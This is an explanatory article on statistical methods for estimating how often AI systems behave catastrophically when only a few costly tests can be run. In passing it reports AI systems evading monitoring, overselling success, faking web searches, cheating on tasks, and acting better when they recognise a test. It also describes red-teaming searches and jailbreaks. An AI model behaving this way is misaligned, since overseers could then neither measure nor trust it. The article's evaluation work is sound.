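# Estimating the Probability of Rare Catastrophic AI Behaviour from a Small Number of Expensive Tests

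## The quantity to be estimated and the cost of estimating it

In AI safety testing, an evaluator, who may work for the developer, a government institute or an outside auditor, has a system that behaves acceptably in ordinary use. The evaluator wants to know how often it would do something catastrophic, such as deleting a production database or giving out a working recipe for a poison gas. The system could receive far more inputs than anyone can test. Each test takes time and money, so the evaluator may be able to run only a few hundred, and if the behaviour is rare enough, none of them will produce it.

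Most methods for estimating a rare event's probability from a few expensive tests predate language models. Structural engineers estimate the chance that a building or bridge fails when its loads and material strengths are uncertain, often using numerical simulations too slow to repeat millions of times. In 1991 the statistician Anthony O'Hagan developed a form of what is now called Bayesian quadrature, which estimates a function's integral from a few evaluations by treating the function itself as uncertain. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) posed the problem for language models as "low probability estimation" and tested several methods on small models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, later listed it among the research priorities of its Alignment Project. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* warns that a system intent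 on subverting human supervision might misbehave only in the cases where supervision will fail, which are too rare for a small benchmark to measure.

### The failure probability

The definition of Wu and Hilton starts from an input distribution D, which gives every possible input x a probability. A model M turns x into an output M(x), and a judge C returns 1 if the output counts as the catastrophic behaviour and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is then

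p = P(C(M(x)) = 1) = ∫ 1[C(M(x)) = 1] f(x) dx,

where f is the probability density of D and the indicator 1[…] equals 1 on inputs that lead to failure and 0 on all others. (For prompts, which are discrete, a sum replaces the integral.) So p is the share of the input distribution's weight that lies on failing inputs.

In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the model is a powerful engineering assistant, x is a project description, M(x) is the action the assistant suggests, and C is a "catastrophe detector" that flags actions leading to large-scale harm. The example assumes that such a detector exists, but the Center admits that nobody yet knows how to build one that catches nearly everything and still leaves a useful assistant unflagged. In practice, the judge is a person, a program or another language model, and it makes mistakes. For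 rare events, false alarms matter most. If the true failure probability is 3 in 10,000 and the judge flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs, about three quarters of the flagged outputs are harmless.

A failure probability is defined only for a particular distribution, model and judge. Choosing the distribution is itself hard, and a bad choice can make a correct calculation useless.

### Two layers of randomness

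The formula above treats M as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Wu and Hilton achieved this by running their models at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Deployed systems usually sample tokens at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Both the input and the model's response to it are then random.

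*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of an input x, written here as r(x), as the probability that x leads to failure when the model samples a new output. The failure probability p is the average of r(x) over inputs, p = E[r(x)]. Very different systems can have the same p. For example, p is 1 in 10,000 both for a system that fails with that probability on every input and for one that always fails on one input in 10,000 and never on the rest. An engineer could find and reproduce the fault in the second system.

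Real systems fall in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, gives an example from capability testing. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

For harmful outputs the second layer can be large. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 plainly harmful requests, without using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round the training). When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once at temperature 0, the judge flagged 1.6% of the answers as harmful. With 10,000 random samples per request, it flagged at least one answer for 74.0% of the requests. Judge errors could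 account for some of that increase, since a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would be enough to flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B under the same procedure, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the increase.

How should an evaluator with a fixed number of runs divide them between the two layers? The variance of a test result splits in two, as Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, sets out: a part from differences between questions and a part from the model's varying answers to the same question. Suppose the evaluator draws m inputs and runs each k times. The variance of the estimated p is

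Var[r(x)]/m + E[r(x)(1 − r(x))]/(mk).

With the total mk fixed, the second term does not change, and the first is smallest when every run uses a new input. Repeating inputs is therefore wasteful for estimating p, unless a new input costs much more to set up than a rerun. Repetition is worthwhile when the evaluator wants r(x) itself. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates r(x) for one fixed prompt, which is how often the model's own sampling leads to a rare event.

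The two layers can be combined mathematically into one. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) pointed out that one can treat the random bits that drive the sampling as part of the input. The model is then deterministic again, and the integral does not change. This creates a problem for any method that relies on similar inputs giving similar results, because two random seeds that differ in one bit may not give similar outputs.

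### From one input to a deployment

What usually matters to a developer or a regulator is whether the behaviour will occur at all during a deployment of n inputs. If the inputs are independent draws from D and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When np is small, the probability of at least one harmful output is close to np. This approximation fails when np is not small, but papers sometimes use it anyway. Angell and colleagues, for example, consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and give the probability as approximately 1. The average is one harmful output a day, but the probability of at least one on a given day is 63%.

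By the same formula, keeping the chance of any failure below 1% over a million inputs requires a p of about 1 in 100 million. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that is nearly certain to occur in deployment can therefore be very unlikely to appear in testing, even if the test inputs come from exactly the same distribution as deployment inputs.

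If the individual risks of the n inputs are known, the exact probability of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1 − r(xᵢ)), which Jones and colleagues call aggregate risk. Averaged over independent draws of the inputs, it reduces to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The independence assumption is weak, because users copy prompts from one another and an automated pipeline may send the same request thousands of times. In the extreme case where all n inputs are copies of a single draw, the chance of at least one failure is lower than the formula gives, but the expected number of failures is still np, so most deployments have none and a few have a great many. The independent formula then overestimates the risk of a catastrophe that must not happen even once, but for harms that add up, it doesn't show how bad the worst case is.

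### Why a test can be expensive

Estimating the probability of rare behaviour requires special methods only because runs are expensive. A short answer from a small model costs a fraction of a cent, so evaluators can find quite rare events by brute force. But the behaviours that most worry them tend to appear in long tasks, where an agent works through many steps with tools in an environment that somebody has to build and run.

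A test has several costs, the first of which is running the agent. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build interactive simulations from videos, the two most expensive models cost about $14 per episode, and the slowest took 82 minutes on average. A run of *FutureSim* (2026), which replays world events to an agent in a simulated environment, cost about $50 with one model and $150 with another. In PaperBench, where an agent has to replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch, one attempt at one paper cost about $400 in model fees, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

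Grading the results also takes money and time. Grading a single PaperBench attempt cost $66 with a small model as judge and would have cost about $830 with a stronger one, which is more than the attempt itself. Human graders are slower. A time-horizon evaluation at METR consists of about 1,000 runs and should in theory take a day, but it takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the infrastructure breaks and partly because several people review the runs flagged for possible cheating.

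Tests like those in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) are at the far end of the cost range. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the research question from an unpublished paper, six days, and $3,000 in model credits, then asked the paper's authors to review its work. The reviews took experts days, and they could study only two papers.

A PaperBench attempt costs $466 including its cheap grading, so 300 runs cost about $140,000. A system with p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ would take about 2,900 runs, on average, to produce one failure. Those runs would cost nearly $1.4 million, and one failure is a poor basis for an estimate. The usual ways of saving money don't help much. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers have cut fixed question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200, but agent benchmarks by at most 3.5.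 Those cuts also preserve only the ranking of models, which is much easier to preserve than the frequency of a rare failure.

### Getting more than a yes or no from each run

When only a few runs are possible, each has to provide more information than the fact that it didn't fail. A *severity score* grades how close an output came to the catastrophic behaviour. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they count 0.75 and above as harmful. Anthropic's evaluation tool Bloom scores runs for the presence of a behaviour and can report either the share scoring at least 7 out of 10 or the average score. The average is easier to estimate, but it doesn't measure how often dangerous outputs occur, and a system with a low average can still occasionally produce them. For rare events, the scores below the threshold are the useful ones, because 300 safe runs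 scoring near 0 are more reassuring than 300 safe runs with several at 6 out of 10.

A good score is not always available. Whether an agent deleted important data has a yes-or-no answer, and Yang and colleagues explain why an evaluator cannot simply replace it with a graded score. The ideal score at any point in a run would be the probability that the run will end in failure. Before the first token, that is the same failure probability the evaluator is trying to estimate. Training a model to predict it requires examples of failure, which occur on average only once in every 1/p ordinary runs.

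Engineers express the same idea with a *limit-state function* g, which is positive when the system is safe and zero or negative when it fails. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form, in which the failure probability is the integral of the input density over the region where g ≤ 0. For a beam, g might be its strength minus the load on it. For an AI system that fails at a severity score of 7 or more, g can be 7 − score. The surface g = 0 is the boundary between safe and failing inputs, and much of the engineering literature is about finding it with few evaluations. This formulation requires inputs to be points in a space where distance is meaningful, which is natural for loads and strengths but much less so for prompts.

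A *surrogate* is a statistical model that predicts the results of tests the evaluator doesn't have the budget to run. The evaluator fits it to the inputs and results already collected, then uses it to predict the results at a million other inputs, which takes little compute. The weighted share of predicted failures is an estimate of p. Predictions near the tested inputs are based on data, but rare failures tend to lie far from those inputs, where predictions depend on the assumptions built into the surrogate.

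One common surrogate is the *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Before any test, it allows for a wide range of possible functions g, and each result narrows the range to functions that pass through or near it. It gives the evaluator a prediction at every input, with an uncertainty that grows with distance from past tests. How fast the uncertainty grows depends on the *kernel*, a function that sets how similar the results at two inputs are expected to be. If the kernel assumes slow variation, one safe run counts as evidence about a wide range of similar tasks, even if the system's behaviour actually varies sharply between them.

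### A running example

A small artificial case allows a comparison of the methods against a known answer. Two numbers describe every task that an agent might receive: u1, say, the time pressure in the task, and u2, the clarity of the instructions. They vary independently, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent's limit-state function is

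g(u1, u2) = min(3.5 − u1, 3.7 + u2),

and it fails when g is at most 0. That happens if the pressure is at least 3.5 standard deviations above average, which has probability 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, or if the clarity is at least 3.7 below, which has probability 1.08 × 10⁻⁴. Both occur together so seldom (about 2.5 times in 100 million) that the sum is accurate enough:

p ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, or one task in about 2,900.

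The two conditions produce two failure regions, which lie in different directions from the average task and meet only far from it. An evaluator who finds one region learns nothing about the other. In most respects, this case is easier than a real evaluation. Tasks have two dimensions rather than thousands, the input distribution is known, the agent is deterministic, and each run gives the exact value of g to any method that can use it.

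The evaluator knows neither the formula for g nor p, and can do only 300 runs. If these are drawn at random, they contain 0.10 failures on average, and there is about a 90% chance that they contain none. The lowest g among them has a median of about 0.54, compared with 3.5 for the average task. If the agent is then used on 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one catastrophic failure is 29%, rising to 97% for 10,000 tasks.

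## Choosing the distribution of inputs

A failure probability depends on the distribution of inputs, so it can't be interpreted unless that distribution is stated. The agent in the running example fails on about one task in 2,900 when time pressure and clarity both follow standard normal distributions. If a customer's tasks had an average time pressure of 1 instead of 0, the same agent would fail on about one in 160.

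Published results often leave out the distribution of inputs. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of test items that a model fails. Some papers call that share a probability of unsafe behaviour, although the benchmark's makers wrote or collected the items themselves. Yu and colleagues prefer terms like "observed frequency". They calculate that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in deployment risk once one accounts for how often each kind of request occurs in real use.

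### Deployment traffic

When a new model replaces an old one, the developer can use the old model's conversations as a sample of relevant inputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a sample predicts misbehaviour, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI releases. They picked user messages at random, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tools. The share of flagged replies was the forecast. After release, they measured the actual rates by grading real traffic in the same way.

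OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model, but they were closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

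Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4. Because the users and model were the same as in deployment, any remaining error had to come from the replay itself. Replay was the main source of the large errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5, so the mix of conversations changed fairly little between releases, at least in chat. They warn that this may not hold when a model gains substantially new abilities or tools.

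The method can't measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million simulated ones. Misbehaviour that nobody has thought to track has to be more common to be detected. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new behaviour once it had occurred ten times. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour has to occur about once in 35,000 to be almost certain of reaching that count. An evaluator with 300 agent runs can draw tasks from logs in the same way, but can't measure rates anywhere near this low by counting failures.

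Agents are also harder to replay, because they edit files and send requests. Running an untested agent on live systems could cause the damage that the evaluator wants to predict. To replay coding sessions of OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, with access to the original session and the code as it stood at the time. When a model was given a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it was wrong 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

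Outside auditors rarely have access to private logs. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still low enough to separate common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour. But OpenAI points out that people who volunteer their chats may not represent users with more sensitive requests, and those requests could matter most for a catastrophic failure.

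Even real traffic varies by source. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, applied the same judges to two sets of coding sessions, one from a public dataset and one from Transluce, the research organisation that did the study. Agents severely evaded monitoring in 1.9% of the public sessions and 0.0% of Transluce's, and severely oversold their success in 1.8% and 0.1%, respectively. Some of the difference may come from the models used rather than the tasks. Either way, a developer who used one set's rates to predict the other's would have been badly wrong.

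### Generated scenarios and artificial distributions

Logs contain little about situations that have not arisen yet, so evaluators write scenarios for these situations or have a language model generate them, as Anthropic's Bloom does. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed models as research assistants inside a simulated AI lab, a situation that would be rare in any public log, to see whether they would sabotage safety research.

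The resulting failure rate depends on whatever produced the scenarios, including the instructions to the generator. If those ask for situations likely to bring out the behaviour, the rate will usually be higher than in deployment, by an unknown factor. To get from there to a deployment probability, the evaluator needs to know how common each type of scenario is:

p = Σ P(type) × P(failure | type).

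Tests can estimate the probability that the AI behaves catastrophically in a given situation, but the probability that the situation arises has to come from logs, surveys or judgement. If the situation has no precedent, that second estimate may be little more than a guess.

A third option is to choose a distribution for mathematical convenience rather than realism. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate prompts from random numbers by a fixed recipe. Anyone can reproduce the distribution exactly and use it to compare models fairly. But Eshra and colleagues say that the results do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. The results also depend heavily on the recipe, and replacing the language model it uses changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude.

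### Turning prompts into coordinates

Bayesian quadrature needs only similarities between inputs. Methods from structural reliability usually need coordinates with a known probability density to guide their search towards failure, but prompts don't come with coordinates or a density.

A *text embedding* is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The evaluator can use it to measure distances between prompts. There is no formula for the density of prompts in this space, but quadrature doesn't need one. The evaluator embeds a large sample of logged prompts, tests 300 of them, fits a Gaussian process to the results and averages its predictions over the whole sample. Methods that search the space for the failure boundary are harder to use, because most points in it correspond to no prompt at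 all. Prompts with similar meanings can also lead to different behaviour. Requests to clear out a test database and a production database may have nearly the same embedding, but only the production request can end in disaster.

*Scenario parameters* are numbers that describe a task. The running example uses two. The evaluator picks a few features, such as the deadline or the agent's level of access, and a template or a language model turns their values into a task. Any continuous feature v with a known cumulative distribution F can be put on the standard normal scale by u = Φ⁻¹(F(v)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For instance, time pressure higher than in 97.7% of tasks becomes u = 2. The resulting space has few dimensions and a known density, which suits every method in the later sections. The drawback is that the parameters leave out other features that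 may matter. If the agent's failures depend on a file name that varies between tasks with the same parameters, they will look random. If the template never produces that file name, the tests cannot find those failures.

*Latent Gaussian vectors* avoid having to choose features. Eshra and colleagues draw a vector z of 200 independent standard normal numbers and turn it into a prompt of 40 tokens. They use a small language model's own embeddings, in which every token is a point in space. For each position ℓ in the prompt they compute

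e_ℓ = μ + C^{1/2} Q R_ℓ z,

where R_ℓ is a random rotation for that position, Q places the result in the embedding space, and μ and C are the mean and covariance of the real token embeddings. They draw Q and the rotations once and then keep them fixed. The token nearest to e_ℓ goes into position ℓ.

This gives reliability methods the space they need, with a prompt at every point. But the recipe doesn't make neighbouring tokens form a sentence, so the prompts are unlikely to resemble users' messages. When Eshra and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts. The severity score also changes in jumps, because moving z slightly either leaves the prompt unchanged or swaps a token, and a swapped token can change the response completely. Many points share the same score, and Eshra and colleagues note that such ties can bias their estimates.

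### Carrying an estimate to another distribution

An evaluator who has run tests under one distribution can sometimes reuse them for another. If refund requests make up 2% of the tests but 10% of deployment, each test on a refund request should count five times. In general, a test at input x gets the weight w(x) = f_new(x)/f(x), the ratio of the new density to the old, and

p_new = ∫ 1[g(x) ≤ 0] w(x) f(x) dx.

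In practice, the evaluator adds up the weights of the failed tests and divides by the total number of tests.

For the customer whose tasks have an average time pressure of 1, the weight is exp(u1 − 0.5), so a test at pressure 0 counts as 0.61 of a test and one at the failure boundary of 3.5 counts as 20. This customer's true failure probability is 6.3 × 10⁻³. With 100,000 tests from the original distribution, of which about 34 would fail, reweighting estimates this probability with a standard error of 1.3 × 10⁻³, about as precise as 3,500 tests on the customer's own tasks. With only 300 original tests, there is a 90% chance of no failures, in which case the estimate is 0 whatever the weights. Running 300 new tests on the customer's tasks would instead produce 1.9 failures on average.

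Suppose another customer uses the agent only in emergencies, with an average pressure of 4. The agent fails on 69% of this customer's tasks, but the reweighted estimate is still 0 nine times out of ten. The highest pressure among 300 original tests has a median of about 2.8, so the tests contain almost nothing from the range where most of this customer's tasks lie. The evaluator can detect this problem before seeing any failures, because the weights, exp(4u1 − 8), should average 1 over the tests but average only about 0.2 in a typical sample.

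The evaluator can also average a surrogate's predictions over the new distribution, since g does not depend on how often each task occurs. For the emergency customer, however, those predictions would be almost entirely extrapolation.

Nobody knows either density for real prompts, but their ratio can be estimated by training a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones and using its odds that a prompt is new. If the classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly, they barely overlap and reweighting will not work. The old distribution may even give some inputs zero probability, for example because they involve a tool that did not yet exist. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could oversample risky conversations and correct with weights, but they concede that this would not help with failures that depend on new tools or abilities.

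### Users who search for failures

All of this assumes that users choose their inputs without caring whether the system fails, but some users want it to fail. In the running example, a user who writes the tasks can set the time pressure above 3.5 and get a failure every time. The probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ measures how often other users reach that region by accident. It doesn't measure how hard the region is to find on purpose.

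Attackers are hard to include in the distribution because neither their share of tasks nor their success rate stays fixed. If a share a of all tasks comes from attackers who succeed with probability s, the overall failure probability is (1 − a)p + as. If one task in 1,000 comes from an attacker and half of these attacks succeed, the failure probability rises from p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.4 × 10⁻⁴, and attackers cause most of the failures. But attackers learn from refusals, and once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, s could go from nearly 0 to nearly 1 in a day without any change to the model. Logs only show attacks on earlier models. Even an attacker with no skill can resend the same prompt until random sampling produces a harmful answer.

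An evaluator can instead fix the attacker, for example as a particular program that may try 100 prompts. Its success rate is then a proper probability, but only for that program, and a better one will have a higher rate. In automated red teaming, a program searches for prompts that make a model fail, adjusting its attempts according to what works. As Eshra and colleagues point out, this finds extreme failures but does not give their probability. The results are still useful because they show that a failure exists and roughly how much effort it takes to find. OpenAI presents its deployment simulation as an addition to red teaming, not a replacement.

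### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell tests from real use and behaves differently in each, tests measure the wrong probability. This is another case where the distributions of test and real inputs don't overlap, because every test contains some sign that real inputs lack. Reweighting the test results therefore can't show how the model behaves without that sign.

Models are very good at telling tests from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read whole transcripts and classify each as one or the other. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, mostly because of obvious cues like exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated deployment transcripts as tests, and the closeness of those two rates is a strong argument for taking test inputs from logs. When it was not asked, however,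 GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was being evaluated in only 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment test runs, depending on the type of test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

This awareness is growing in several model families. Anthropic inspected Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states and found that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three other recent models (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months. However, in Apollo Research figures reported by Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol voiced such awareness in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier GPT-5.5 checkpoint, though a model that mentions tests less often may still notice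 them.

A model's awareness of being tested matters for p only if it changes behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, described experiments in which removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. In one case, Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 related to fake or suspicious content, and the model then spoke less about tests and misbehaved more. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

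Tests can also make models look less safe than they are, the reverse of what the results above suggest. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in agent safety evaluations and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but models did much better when told the evaluation's correct purpose and much worse when told an incorrect one. The models seem to have done badly partly because they guessed wrong about what the test was for. Because the direction of the error varies, an evaluator cannot correct for test awareness with a standard factor.

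OpenAI is starting to track the gap between evaluations and real use directly. This requires deployment data, which exist only for misbehaviour common enough to have occurred in deployment. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the evaluator has to assume that the gap is no larger than for milder misbehaviour. A model that deliberately avoided catastrophic behaviour until it had ruled out being tested would violate that assumption.

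## What can be inferred from counting failures

The simplest way to estimate the failure probability p is to draw n inputs from the input distribution, run the system on each one, and divide the number of failures k by n. This requires no assumption about which inputs resemble each other, so it works for prompts as well as for beams, but it needs many runs.

The estimate k/n is correct on average. Its variance is p(1 − p)/n, so its standard error as a fraction of p is

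√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

The accuracy therefore depends on np, the expected number of failures. An error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which the agent in the running example would produce in about 293,000 runs. At $466 a run, the price of a PaperBench attempt, those runs would cost $137 million. With 300 runs, the standard error is about three times p itself. The estimate is 0 nine times out of ten, and otherwise it is at least 1/300, which is about ten times p.

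### The bound after zero failures

An estimate of 0 is useless on its own, but a clean result does count against high failure rates. If the system fails with probability p, the chance of n clean independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator picks a small α, usually 0.05, and finds the p at which this chance drops to α:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p_upper = 1 − α^(1/n).

The evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that p is at most p_upper, because any higher p would have made the clean result less than 5% likely. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the bound is close to 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical journal article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

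In the running example, 300 clean runs give an upper bound of 0.0099, which is 29 times the true value. One failure among the 300 would raise it to 0.0157. Getting the bound down to the true 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ would take nearly 8,800 clean runs, and this agent would complete that many without a failure only 5% of the time. A developer who needs p to be below 1 in 100 million, as in the earlier example of a million-input deployment, would need about 300 million clean runs to bring the bound that low.

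The 95% refers to how often the procedure gives a true bound over many repetitions. For this agent the bound is always true, because even zero failures, the best possible result, gives a bound above p. The same holds for every system with p below 0.0099. Zero failures in 300 runs is therefore weak evidence for telling a system that fails once in 1,000 tasks from one that fails once in a billion.

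### Adding a prior

A confidence bound does not use anything the evaluator knew before testing. A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior distribution for p and updates it with the test results. (Priors on the whole function g come later.) The usual choice is a Beta distribution, with density proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). After k failures in n runs, the Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so a and b work like counts of earlier failures and clean runs.

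Two common default priors are the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which makes every value of p equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0 and 1. The other two priors in the table have a mean of 10⁻⁴ and come from *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022). Each row shows what an evaluator would conclude after 300 runs without a failure.

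| Prior | Mean of p | 95% upper bound | Bound ÷ true p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 9.9 × 10⁻³ | 29 |
| Beta(½, ½) | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 6.4 × 10⁻³ | 19 |
| Beta(0.1, 1,000) | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 |
| Beta(1, 10,000) | 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.85 |

The uniform prior gives almost exactly the same bound as the confidence bound. The Jeffreys prior gives a bound a third lower, although people use both priors to express a lack of prior knowledge. If the evaluator had seen 30 failures, switching between the two priors would change the estimate by less than 2%.

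When no failure has occurred, the evaluator's answer depends mostly on the prior. With a Beta(1, 10,000) prior, the upper bound is below the true value, and it was already 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ before the first test. This prior is equivalent to a uniform prior plus 9,999 hypothetical clean runs, so 300 real ones hardly change the bound.

### The worst prior that fits

Few evaluators could defend a complete prior distribution for p, but some could defend one or two statements about it, such as "I am 90% confident that p is at most 10⁻⁴". *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only such statements. Infinitely many priors fit the example above, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable answer after the tests. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method for assessing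 safety-critical software.

Suppose the evaluator wants to claim that p is at most b = 10⁻³, and started with confidence θ = 0.9 that p is at most ε = 10⁻⁴. After n clean runs, the probability of the claim is A/(A + B). Here A adds up the prior weight on values of p up to b, with each value multiplied by its likelihood (1 − p)ⁿ, and B does the same for values above b. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the solution, which comes from making A as small and B as large as the stated belief allows:

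- A weight of θ has to lie between 0 and ε, where it supports the claim. It supports it least at ε itself, where clean runs are least likely.
- The remaining 1 − θ can lie anywhere above ε. It does the most damage just above b, where the claim is false but clean runs are still as likely as they can be.

The worst prior therefore has only two points, and the guaranteed confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

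For n = 300 this is 0.873/(0.873 + 0.074) = 0.92, so the whole test budget raises the guaranteed confidence from 0.90 to 0.92. Reaching 0.95 takes 830 clean runs, and reaching 0.99 takes 2,663. The guaranteed confidence in the original statement, that p is at most 10⁻⁴, never rises above 0.90, because the remaining 10% of the probability could lie just above 10⁻⁴, where clean runs are almost as likely as at 10⁻⁴ itself.

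The same 300 runs are much more informative about how likely the next run is to fail, which is the question Bishop and colleagues asked. Before testing, the worst prior puts the doubtful 10% on a system that always fails, so the chance of failure is just over 10%. The 300 clean runs rule out that system. The worst prior now puts the doubtful 10% at about p = 0.0036, and the chance that the next run fails is at most 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. Clean runs are strong evidence against systems that fail often, which accounted for nearly all of the initial risk, but they do little to exclude systems with p just above 10⁻³.

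But 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ is below the true value of 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. The result is conservative only given the evaluator's stated confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁴, and in this example p is higher. The method protects against errors from details the evaluator left out of the prior, but not against a confident belief that is false.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved the corresponding problem for the chance that the next m runs will all be clean. They divide the possible values of p into ranges, each with a stated prior probability, and show that the worst prior puts each range's weight at a single point. In the running example, their formula gives at least an 86% chance that the next 1,000 tasks will be clean. The true chance is 71%, and a uniform prior would have given 23%.

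The exact shape of a prior can greatly affect how much testing an assessor needs. With a full uniform prior, an assessor needs 4,602 clean demands to claim a 99% chance that the next 46 will succeed. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of p and assumes the worst about everything else, the requirement rises to between 39,294 and 46,861, depending on where the ranges meet. The uniform prior's exact shape therefore reduces the required testing by about nine tenths, although an assessor usually has no reason to believe in that shape.

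Their solution also covers tests with failures. If the assessor has stated probabilities for only two ranges of p, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, however many runs succeed. This is because the worst prior puts the lower range's weight at p = 0, which the failure rules out, and the upper range's weight next to p = 1. The evaluator in the running example made only one statement, so one failure would have this effect. To avoid it, the assessor needs at least three ranges and an argument that the system is probably very reliable but not perfect.

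For systems that might be perfect, Bishop and colleagues let the assessor give p = 0 its own probability. Enough runs without failure can then bring confidence in perfection close to certainty, even if it started small. This approach could suit a simple, formally verified program. Salako and Zhao point out that software for autonomous vehicles cannot be expected to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. The same applies to an agent built on a language model.

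### When the runs are not independent

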